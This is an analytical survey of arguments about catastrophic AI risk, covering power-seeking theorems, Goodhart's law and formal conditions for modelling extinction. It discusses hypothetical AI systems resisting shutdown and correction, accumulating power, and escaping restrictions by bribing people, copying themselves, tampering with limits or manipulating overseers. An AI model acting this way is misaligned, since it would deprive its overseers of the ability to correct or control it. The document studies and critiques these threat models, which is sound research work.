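In *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on the paper, Rory Svarc of Arb Research concentrates on the alignment route. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI systems will have goals that conflict with some people's, but compares them to nation states, which also have long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict with people. We would want a more specific mechanism before concluding that powerful states will destroy humanity. Svarc doesn't think instrumental convergence is enough either. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always pursue more.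 Svarc thinks the argument needs a much stronger claim, and the one he formulates is close to Bensinger's catastrophic convergence.

He also examines the evidence that current training methods will fail. Cappelen and colleagues cite research in which systems learned unintended goals despite correct feedback. But those researchers designed many of their examples to produce this result, and they warn that the examples provide little evidence of how often it happens. In one example, a model asks the user an unnecessary question before doing a sum.

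If Svarc is right, he has removed some reasons for a low s₃ but given none for a high one. This matters because raising s₃ from 0.5 to 0.9 would divide the estimate of doom by five.

Svarc reports that Cappelen and colleagues consider the challenges to each route "structurally independent" of the challenges to the others. Even so, the routes may fail together, since a society too disorganized to agree on a ban will probably also be bad at oversight. In that case, multiplying separate estimates of the four routes' chances of failure will underestimate the danger, for the same reason as in the three-node example.

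### Which outcome to divide

Carlsmith's argument and the survival stories have the same logical form, although one paper lists steps to disaster and the other lists ways to survive. In both, catastrophe requires every item on the list to go wrong. But readers estimate the probability that each step happens in the first case, and that each way to survive works in the second. Someone who thinks it prudent to give any speculative claim about the future only a 20% probability would therefore put the risk at 0.16% when given four steps to disaster, but at 41% when given four ways to survive.

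Carlsmith tried to guard against this effect by restating his premises as reasons to expect things to be fine. His short positive version gives a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070, a 65% chance that alignment is not much harder if they can, and an 80% chance that misaligned systems do not disempower us if alignment is much harder. Together these give a 95% chance of survival. Soares replied that this changes the wording but not the structure, since survival still needs only one thing to go right. A reader who gives 50% to each of three such chances gets an 87.5% chance of survival.

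He offered a version in which survival to 2070 is the outcome that requires every condition to hold: humanity has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers take it seriously and are competent. Somebody trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival, though these were not his own estimates. Harms's illustration is more extreme. If humanity must survive each of the next hundred years, and a 99% chance sounds about right for any one year, the risk of extinction is 63%.

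Eli Lifland raised a related objection in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that the report's framing is closer to avoiding a catastrophe than to reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely. For example, Carlsmith's calculation would probably count it as a success if people first built APS systems in 2069 and had no idea how to control them.

Carlsmith found Soares's survival argument helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three conditions. People might survive a short timeline, or solve an easy problem without being very competent. Let s be the chance of survival when at least one condition is missing, and suppose that survival is certain when all three hold. Then

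P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775 · s.

If s is 0.5, the probability of survival is 61%. For it to reach Carlsmith's 95%, s has to be about 0.94. Anyone who accepts both his 5% and the three figures in Soares's example must therefore believe that humanity would nearly always survive even if it lacked enough time, an easy problem or competent researchers. Someone who doesn't believe this must change one of the other numbers.

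## Instrumental convergence as a theorem about decision processes

Two of Carlsmith's premises, that alignment is hard and that misaligned systems will seek power, depend on the older claim that power is useful for almost any goal. Omohundro and Bostrom supported this claim with examples and informal reasoning. The best-known later attempt to prove it is by Alexander Turner and four co-authors, who stated a version of it as a theorem about Markov decision processes, the mathematical models behind much of reinforcement learning. Philosophers who have criticized their work mostly accept the proofs but dispute what they show about AI.

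### What the informal claim leaves open

Bostrom (2012) calls some instrumental values convergent because attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a "wide range" of final goals and in many situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates claims about what would help an agent achieve its goals (*goal realization*) from claims about what the agent will do (*goal pursuit*). For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that the argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim he calls *catastrophic goal pursuit*, which is close to Bensinger's catastrophic convergence.

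Bostrom's wording leaves other questions open. An "intelligent agent" could be an ideal planner or a trained neural network that has learned odd behaviors. A claim about a "wide range" of goals requires a measure over goals, as "most" did in Erhardt's argument. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin adds that the argument requires an account of what it is to *promote* a goal, and contends that neither of the two leading accounts supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

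Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that the concept of power has little explicit role in Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers. Those papers list separate goals, such as survival, resources and the preservation of final goals, and later writers grouped most of these under "power". Anyone who formalizes "agents tend to seek power" is therefore starting from a summary of the original papers.

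Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an early formal version of the instrumental convergence thesis in 2016. As Tarsney describes it, they divide the world into separate regions and let an agent allocate resources among them, with fixed rules for how each region changes and how resources yield more resources. Because the result depends on so many details of one environment, it gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

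### A machine with an off switch

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) look for a result that holds in many environments. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has finite sets of states and actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy yields the highest expected total reward. Later rewards may count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues fix everything in the MDP except the reward function and ask which actions are optimal as the rewards vary.

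A smaller example than theirs shows the main idea. A machine in the state Start can shut down, which puts it in the state Off forever. Or it can stay on, which takes it to the state On, from which it can go to A, B or C and remain there. Suppose that the reward of each state is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, and that the machine cares only about its average reward in the long run. Start and On then make no difference, because the machine spends just one step in each. Its best policy is to head for whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Each of them is equally likely to have it, so

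P(shutting down is optimal) = 1/4

P(staying on is optimal) = 3/4.

If the machine could choose among 999 final states after staying on, the second figure would be 99.9%. It usually stays on because most of the final states it might prefer can be reached only that way, not because it values survival for its own sake.

The result depends on patience. If the rewards are uniform draws between 0 and 1, staying on is better whenever

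R(Off) < (1 − γ) · R(On) + γ · max{R(A), R(B), R(C)}.

The right-hand side averages (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, because the best of three uniform draws averages 3/4. A uniform draw falls below any number *y* between 0 and 1 with probability *y*, so staying on is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/4. A machine that looks only one step ahead (γ = 0) is as likely to shut down as to stay on.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average value an optimal agent could attain from it, over a distribution of reward functions. They write it in capitals to separate it from the everyday word:

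POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy for reward function R starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its starting state. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. With uniform rewards, Off has a POWER of 1/2 and On has a POWER of 3/4.

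This definition does not make it trivially true that optimal policies seek POWER. Turner had run into a version of the triviality problem in his earlier work. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he called one link he had shown between power and convergence "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable, and he withdrew an earlier description of his results for that reason. The later paper includes a small environment in which the action leading to more POWER is less likely to be optimal. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. The first state gives access to three final states, including both of those available from the second, but an agent that wants one of those two gets there sooner through the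 second state.

### What "most reward functions" means

The theorem relies on symmetry because real designers do not draw rewards independently from a distribution. For any reward function that gives Off the highest reward of the four final states, swapping the rewards of Off and A gives A the highest reward and makes staying on optimal. Two different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour staying on. Swapping Off with B or with C produces two further sets of functions that favour staying on, which makes the ratio three to one. Four distinct rewards can be assigned to the final states in 24 ways. Shutting down is optimal in 6 of these and staying on in 18.

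Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements the *orbit* of a reward function. Their result, simplified, applies when the options available after one action include a relabelled copy of the options available after another. In every orbit, at least as many reward functions then favour the first action as favour the second. "Most" therefore means at least half of the reward functions that aren't tied between the two actions, which is weaker than it sounds. The figure of three quarters comes from the example, which allows three separate swaps. Turner and colleagues leave open whether, in general, a million possible swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one.

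The theorem also gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, although some may be likelier than others in practice, according to a footnote in the paper. For example, a careful designer might give Off the highest reward. An optimal machine would then always shut down, but the theorem would still be true, because the machine would stay on under 18 of the 24 rearrangements of her reward function.

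The same reasoning applies to large environments, such as the video game Pac-Man. Walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other states reachable. For most reward functions over the game's states, it is therefore optimal for a patient agent to avoid dying immediately, even though hardly any of these functions resemble the game's actual score.

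### The theorem compared with the claim

| | Omohundro and Bostrom | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Highly capable AI systems | Optimal policies |
| Goals | A wide range of final goals | Reward functions over states, counted by rearrangement |
| Situations | A wide range | Finite MDPs with suitable symmetries |
| What is useful | Survival, resources, stable goals and so on | Access to more options |
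| Conclusion | Many agents will probably pursue these things | At least half of each orbit favours keeping options open |

The top row matters because trained systems are rarely optimal, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. An appendix illustrates the problem with a lottery. Some policy would have you pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you therefore have the power to win. POWER overstates the power of a system that doesn't know how to use its options. Turner and colleagues still expected their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies, because the field aims to make such policies closer to optimal.

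A harder problem is that the theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal, while a trained system's goal may differ from its reward, as Erhardt's analogy with evolution suggests. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but says it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That worry is reasonable, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorem doesn't support.

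The model contains one agent and no people, so it also doesn't show that having more options means having more power over people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. Each friend has complete power over the order, and none has taken power from anyone else. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents.

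"Shutdown" in the model also means a state the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. A patient machine therefore loses almost nothing by being off if it is sure someone will switch it back on a moment later. The argument for resisting shutdown applies mainly to permanent shutdown, or to a shutdown during which someone changes the machine's goals.

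The paper states that its results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power. Turner (2022) went further in his thesis abstract, writing that his theorems suggest an agent "would very probably resist correction", because most agent goals conflict with ours. That inference needs the extra premise that the agent's goal is something like a random pick from the orbit.

### Retargetable decision-makers

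Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed the assumption of optimality in a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They noticed that the swapping argument works for any procedure whose choice we can redirect by changing a parameter, such as a reward function. They call these procedures *retargetable*. One of their examples is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses option A if the number is 1 and option B otherwise. Exchanging 1 for any other number redirects the choice from A to B, and five of the six settings lead to B. A procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

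In the off-switch example, a machine that seeks the *lowest* reward also stays on three quarters of the time, since the lowest reward is equally likely to be in any of the four final states. So does a machine that ignores rewards and picks a final state by rolling a four-sided die. This makes the theorem far more general, but it also takes it further from Bostrom's argument. Bostrom thought that capable agents would seek power because they would see how useful it is. The machine with the die stays on just as often without any such reasoning. The theorem supports roughly the same conclusion as Bostrom's argument, but for a different reason, which is that three of the four final states require the machine to stay on.

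*The Veto Variable* (2026), a recent paper on human override of AI systems, notes that the sequel widens the class of decision rules but still describes tendencies across a space of goals rather than any fixed agent. It also discusses a result for trained agents, apparently Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár's 2023 theorem. The theorem assumes that a trained agent acquires *some* goal consistent with its training, and its conclusions are about the whole set of such goals. This replaces the idealization of optimality with another idealization.

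In the off-switch example, the probability that shutting down is optimal depends heavily on what training covered. Suppose training has fixed how the machine ranks jobs A, B and C but never involved shutdown. If Off's reward is still an independent draw, the probability that it beats the other three is still 1/4, so knowing which job ranks highest doesn't change the probability. If training has also fixed the highest job's reward at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Off's reward is a uniform draw on the same scale, the probability falls to 1/10. But if training included shutdown and reliably gave it the highest reward, the machine will always shut down. We can't determine which of these cases resembles a real system by counting goals.

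### Thorstad's objections

In his 2026 paper, which grew out of the working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad objects, among other things, that Turner and colleagues proved the wrong premise. He reads them as supporting the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will resist shutdown. That claim would answer people who say we could simply switch such an agent off, but it assumes that such agents will exist. His reading is a little uncharitable, because the theorem also covers harmless goals: an agent that wants to save the whales has some reason to stay on too. But he is right that Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity.

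His most inventive objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do by staying in the outside world, so Turner and colleagues' own theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the off-switch example, replacing Off with nine dream states lowers the probability that staying on is optimal from 3/4 to 3/12, or 1/4.

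Thorstad considers two replies that defenders of the theorem could make and sees a problem with each. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy fix. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second reply but points out that defenders who make it can no longer rely on counting states. If nine dream states matter no more than one, we can't infer much about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state in the model.

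A defender could count *features* of states instead, such as how many paperclips exist or how many people are alive. Dreamland would then offer few options, because nothing outside it changes while the agent counts sheep. This seems like the right repair, but it makes the result depend on which features the agent cares about, and the theorem was meant to avoid such assumptions.

Thorstad also argues that rearranged goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the goals it has, even if most rearrangements of them would have led it to act otherwise. He denies that the existence of these rearrangements shows that the agent could easily have had one of those other goals. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who likes robbing old ladies, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have been that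 person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the share of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it doesn't increase the danger.

Like Erhardt's count of utility functions, a count of rearrangements is not a probability. But this doesn't show that the probability of a bad goal is low. Thorstad's parents and society raised him to value other people, and he has a brain that evolved among people who mostly did the same. Bensinger's second premise was about whether training gives AI systems anything as reliable. Thorstad is fairly optimistic, partly because language models understand moral reasons well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible reasons. But Bensinger had already granted that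 an AI would understand human values, and a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the power to act.

### Gallow's random desires and Tarsney's reply

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. He finds that even then, instrumental rationality favours only certain kinds of choices. One bias is toward choices that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent must choose between two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, and that its utility for each of the four outcomes is an independent uniform draw. Averaging two draws makes extreme values rarer, so the coin toss is the best option somewhat less often, about 29% of the time against about 35% for each certain outcome. Gallow also finds a bias toward preserving one's desires, which agrees with Bostrom, and Thorstad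 reports that Gallow finds one toward keeping options open.

None of these amounts to a bias toward disempowering humanity. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that getting rid of people might even reduce the agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. Gallow wrote the paper on a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, which warned of extinction from AI in a 2023 statement, so the criticism did not come from someone hostile to the field.

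In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the bias toward preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, their argument also weakens Häggström's case that a paperclip maximizer would nearly always keep its goal.

Tarsney's paper is the main formal reply to both Gallow and Thorstad. He replaces the MDP, in which rewards add up over time, with decision trees in which an agent has a utility for each final outcome. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about from there. He then assumes we know almost nothing about the agent's goals. Its utility function comes from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and rules out no pattern of utilities, except that it gives complete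 indifference zero probability. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position whose lotteries include all those of the alternative and some others. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the position with the larger set with probability 1.

Gallow objected that the value of power becomes a tautology if we define power as the ability to pursue our ends without sacrificing anything. Tarsney replies that his results have consequences even though the proofs are fairly elementary. An agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is better in every direction. The machine that rolls a die would not, so this result recovers some of what the theorem about retargetable procedures lost. The results also cover several of the goals on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. Survival usually doesn't reduce an agent's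 options, because a surviving agent can do nothing, as a dead one would. Free information doesn't reduce them either, because the agent can ignore it. Tarsney considers the case for resources more tenuous.

He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second, while an agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Neither position is simply more powerful, and we can't predict the choice without knowing which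 kind of agent it is.

Most real choices involve trade-offs like this one, which limits how well we can predict behaviour from Tarsney's positive results. He thinks they are more informative about an agent with a good chance of *near-absolute* power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost for certain. An agent with nearly any goal would find such power attractive, unless it already had very good prospects or stood to lose a lot by trying. In a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people have rivals, we may learn little from instrumental convergence. The formal argument is therefore strongest if a single system could overpower everyone else, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume. Carlsmith had tried to rely less on that assumption.

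Tarsney explicitly says he has not shown that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". He is right, but the 50% would have to come from evidence about training.

### Turner's reservations

Turner already doubted the framework in a September 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that maximizing an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the kinds of alignment we want, and cited the power-seeking paper as part of the reason. If maximizing almost any objective over outcomes gives a system reasons to stay on and keep its options open, designers may do better to build something that isn't a maximizer. This use of the theorem doesn't require any assumption about which goals training is likely to produce.

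In a 2024 post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner criticized the work more harshly. He wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on proving power-seeking theorems, and blamed the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximize reward. During training, rewards determine how the algorithm changes the network, but the finished network need not try to obtain reward, just as a child who learned manners through praise need not spend her life seeking it. Turner thinks this mistake is serious in the first paper and less so in the sequel, and he added disclaimers to the first.

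He still considers the theorems informative about the default incentives of a system that chooses its actions by their results, for example by how many diamonds they lead to.

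## Goodhart's law and the question of which models can test an argument

Turner and colleagues asked what an optimal agent would do if its goal could be almost anything. Developers are more likely to give a system a goal that is roughly right, such as a measure that usually rises and falls with what they want. According to *Goodhart's law*, which comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1970s work on British monetary policy, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a school that pays teachers according to test scores may get higher scores but worse-educated pupils.

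Stuart Russell applied a similar idea to AI in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short comment for the website Edge. He considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If we care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

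The remark gives no reason why improving one thing would disturb another, and the argument needs one. A system whose objective omits a variable is indifferent to that variable and could just as well leave it unchanged.

### A budget of ten

Suppose a machine divides a town's budget of 10 between roads (x) and clinics (y). The townspeople's utility is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either is worth less to them than the one before. The machine's objective, or *proxy*, is √x alone. If the town starts at (5, 5), its utility is

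√5 + √5 ≈ 4.47.

The town has already spent its whole budget, so the machine can improve the roads only by taking money from the clinics. It keeps moving money until the allocation is (10, 0), where utility is √10 ≈ 3.16. The proxy has risen from 2.24 to 3.16, while the townspeople's utility has fallen by 29%.

The machine closes the clinics mainly because they share a budget with the roads. If each had a separate budget of 5, the machine would leave the clinics alone, even though its proxy would still ignore them completely. With a shared budget, it will close the last clinic if doing so improves the roads even slightly.

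The loss also depends on diminishing returns. If utility were x + y, (10, 0) would be as good as (5, 5). It depends on the starting point too. If the town began by spending 2 on each and leaving 6 unspent, its utility would rise from 2.83 to 3.16, so it would be better off with the machine despite losing its clinics.

A town that starts at (1, 9) has a utility of 4. As the machine moves money to roads, utility rises to 4.47 at (5, 5), falls back to 4 at (9, 1) and ends at 3.16. Anyone who checked the proxy only during the first half would conclude that it was a good measure.

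### The theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) generalizes this example. A state of the world consists of amounts of L attributes that people care about. Utility U is continuous and increases with every attribute. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and increases with every attribute. In the town, C is x + y − 10. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and a robot increases it gradually, either toward its highest feasible value or without limit.

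Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. The proof works like the clinics example. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly to improve the proxy, so the process would not have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal".

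The second theorem is about how bad the result can be. It concerns the set of feasible states with utility of at least u, and whether this set is *compact* (closed and bounded) for every u. Loosely, compactness means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when the following is true: for every level u, every proxy that omits something and every attribute it omits, a low enough floor for that attribute guarantees that utility ends at u or lower. (If the process never settles, utility keeps dipping to about that level or below.)

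Compactness leads to a loss because it guarantees that some state has the highest proxy value among those with utility of at least u. From that state, if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough, the robot can lower the attribute a bit further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so the robot must end up outside the set, where utility is below u.

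The budget example illustrates only the first theorem, because the town can't spend less than nothing on clinics. We can illustrate the second by changing utility to −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ and letting y become negative, as a measure of health might if a town could make people ill. Utility at (5, 5) is about −0.01. If the floor for y is 0, the machine brings utility down to −1. If the floor is −5, utility ends at about −148, and if it is −10, at about −22,000. Each further unit of decrease in y lowers utility by more than the last, while further gains in x add almost nothing.

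The abstract's phrase "arbitrarily low overall utility" means that for any loss we name, some floor is low enough to produce it. Losses in a single world are still limited, because once its floors are fixed, utility cannot fall below its value when every attribute is at its floor. The theorem does not establish how low the floors are in our world.

Even in the paper's own example, the loss is limited. A platform that recommends content has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the designers use the sum of the first two as the proxy, the system ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the others. Utility is then 14.1, compared with a possible 20. An attribute's square is smallest at zero, so lowering the attribute below zero would free no resources.

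Russell wrote "often", while the first theorem applies to every proxy of the right kind. The extra strength comes from assumptions he did not state. The attributes must compete for resources, and more of each proxy attribute must always count as better. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions his remark on the second point. An AI whose task is to make exactly 15 widgets seems to have little reason to take over the world, unlike one that wants as many as possible. The post replies that if the AI's utility is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, then its expected utility is

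−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Even when the average is exactly 15, the AI can do better by reducing the variance. In an uncertain world, this might mean controlling its suppliers and removing people who could interfere. The algebra is correct, but the incentive shrinks as the variance falls. Once the variance is 0.01, further control can gain the AI at most 0.01, so a small penalty for taking control would outweigh the benefit.

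Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. A suitable proxy then rises only when utility does, but the robot must protect things that nobody has listed. The second is for a person to update the proxy at regular intervals, which helps if the robot wastes nothing, does not change the world too quickly, and always has a proxy containing the attributes that matter most at the margin. In the town that starts at (1, 9), an extra unit is worth three times as much on roads as on clinics, so roads are the right proxy until the town reaches (5, 5). Together, the two remedies can lead to the best feasible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder the updates. Their robot has no means of doing so, so the model can't be used to test whether a capable system would try, as instrumental convergence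 suggests it would.

### Errors other than omission

A proxy can mislead even if it omits nothing. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes how searching for the option with the highest estimated value also selects for estimates that are too high. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 3.2 units too high. A system can have this problem without comparing plans one by one, because gradient ascent on a faulty estimate also moves toward options whose value is overestimated.

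*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theorem about a different mistake, in which the proxy rewards something that is only useful as a means. In its main example, an agent can collect a large reward M at its real goal, but must then wait a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives M/20 for being at an intermediate goal, the agent gets the highest average proxy reward by staying there forever. This small error has a severe effect because the agent can collect the M/20 at every step.

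These results concern particular kinds of error in particular environments. Carlsmith calls the literature on Goodhart's law under extreme optimization the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for the fragility of value, but adds that it needs much more detail on when and why a proxy diverges from true utility.

### A law about extinction

None of these theorems refers to extinction. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) define an extinction-level version of Goodhart's law: virtually any goal specification, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a formal model would have to contain to help evaluate an argument for it.

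They call this the *weak* version because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimization. Someone who thinks no real system will optimize that hard can accept it without worrying. A *quantitative* version would specify how much optimization causes how much harm. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a companion series of posts on LessWrong, therefore separates the two questions.

A story about a rocket illustrates their method. Alice has built a rocket and expects it to land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now, the Moon will move, and the rocket is too slow to arrive first. A model can help settle this dispute even if it is inaccurate in many ways, but not if it leaves out the Moon's motion. Bob's argument therefore gives us a list of things any useful model must include. The list may be incomplete. For example, it omits the Moon's diameter, which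 also affects whether the rocket hits it.

The corresponding argument about AI, in shortened form, is:

1. Our attempts to specify what we value will be imperfect, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
2. An agent with a misspecified goal will have reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can take apart almost anything for resources.
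3. Taken to the extreme, this disruption will kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
4. Restrictions will not stop a sufficiently powerful agent, because it can act through people or institutions, build copies or tools, tamper with the restrictions, or do something nobody foresaw.

Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It might bribe someone to act for it, upload its code to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or find a way to "hack" its overseer's mind. They consider the argument representative but do not claim it is the best available.

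### The conditions

They derive one condition from each step and add two general ones:

- **Accuracy as an aim (NC0).** Whoever built or chose the model must have tried to make it reasonably accurate. The rules of chess are a good model of chess but not of a war between medieval kingdoms.
- **No ready-made values (NC1).** Things that matter to people, such as harm or happiness, can't be basic elements of the model. A model in which an agent chooses between buttons labelled "help" and "harm" fails.
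- **A world that comes apart (NC2).** The agent must be able to modify or dismantle virtually any part of its environment. The virtual conference platform Gather Town has many parts, but they are inert.
- **Possible extinction (NC3).** Some outcomes must represent the end of humanity. Crashing the boat in the racing game Coast Runners might represent the captain's death, but not everyone's.
- **Ways around restrictions (NC4).** The model must include at least one of the following: other agents or optimizing processes that respond flexibly; the possibility of self-copying; restrictions that exist inside the environment; or dynamics unknown to the designer. Diplomacy, a strategy game of negotiation, has the first when smart humans play it. The Sims, whose simulated people are too inflexible, does not.
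- **Solvability (FS).** An outstanding team of experts must be able to find near-optimal strategies for the goals in question and prove that they are near-optimal. Simple Markov decision processes and some variants of poker pass, while the real world fails.

The last condition differs from the others because a model that fails it can still be useful for experiments, although nobody can prove much about it.

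NC4 is too easy to satisfy if we want a test that could count against the argument as well as support it. The fourth step requires only one way around the restrictions. If a model allows only copying and the agent escapes that way, the model supports the step. But if the agent fails to escape, a defender can say that it would have succeeded by persuading someone. A model that could count against the step would need to include all four routes, and a defender could still suggest a fifth.

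### The budget example under these conditions

The budget example is solvable, since anyone can find the machine's best policy and prove that it is best, but it does badly on almost every other criterion. Its purpose is to make the arithmetic easy, so it fails NC0 as a model of AI catastrophe. It also fails NC1, because the model includes the value of clinics as a number and stipulates that the proxy omits it. The example therefore can't test the first step of the argument, that specifications are imperfect, because it assumes it.

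Whether the model meets NC2 depends on how strictly we read the condition. The machine can convert every clinic into roads, but it can't change the total budget, and the town contains nothing else to dismantle. For NC3, we could label y = 0 "extinction", but the label would have no connection to what makes extinction bad, because the state (10, 0), in which everyone is dead, would have a utility of 3.16, while the poor but living town at (2, 2) would have only 2.83.

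The example fails all four parts of NC4. It has no other agents, and the machine can't copy itself. The machine also can't tamper with the limit x + y ≤ 10, which is a fact of arithmetic, and nothing happens that the designer did not foresee. The general theorem fails NC1 and NC4 for much the same reasons, since it also takes attributes and constraints as given.

A model that fails the conditions can still show that an inference needs another premise. If someone argues that a machine will damage whatever its proxy ignores, the budget example with separate budgets is a counterexample, even though it is unrealistic. But a model needs to resemble the world if we want to use it to find out whether the missing premise is true. The power-seeking theorems, with their idealized agents, are useful in a similar way.

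### Too complex to analyse?

Kovarik and colleagues observe that each condition seems to make a model more complex, so a model that meets them all may be too complex to analyze rigorously. Studying extremely powerful AI through experiments, meanwhile, may require building it. They conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

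The paper draws a cautious conclusion from limited evidence, and it does not prove that the conditions are incompatible. None of the environments in its appendix meets the first five conditions and is also solvable, but most of them were designed to show that the conditions are independent of each other, and several contain simulated Earths or human players. Someone looking specifically for a small, solvable model might find one.

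The conditions also apply to a model meant to test the whole argument at once. Alice and Bob could measure the rocket's direction in one model and compare its speed with the Moon's in another. Kovarik and colleagues allow for this and hope that simpler models of independent sub-problems will be informative. But some steps depend on each other. For example, how much an agent gains from disrupting its environment depends on which restrictions it can get around.

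### Can evidence count against the argument?

If neither a model nor a safe experiment can test an argument, its defenders may never have to give it up. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It objects that a theory about deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. It does not demand evidence that a hostile superintelligence already exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the dispute, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and open by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

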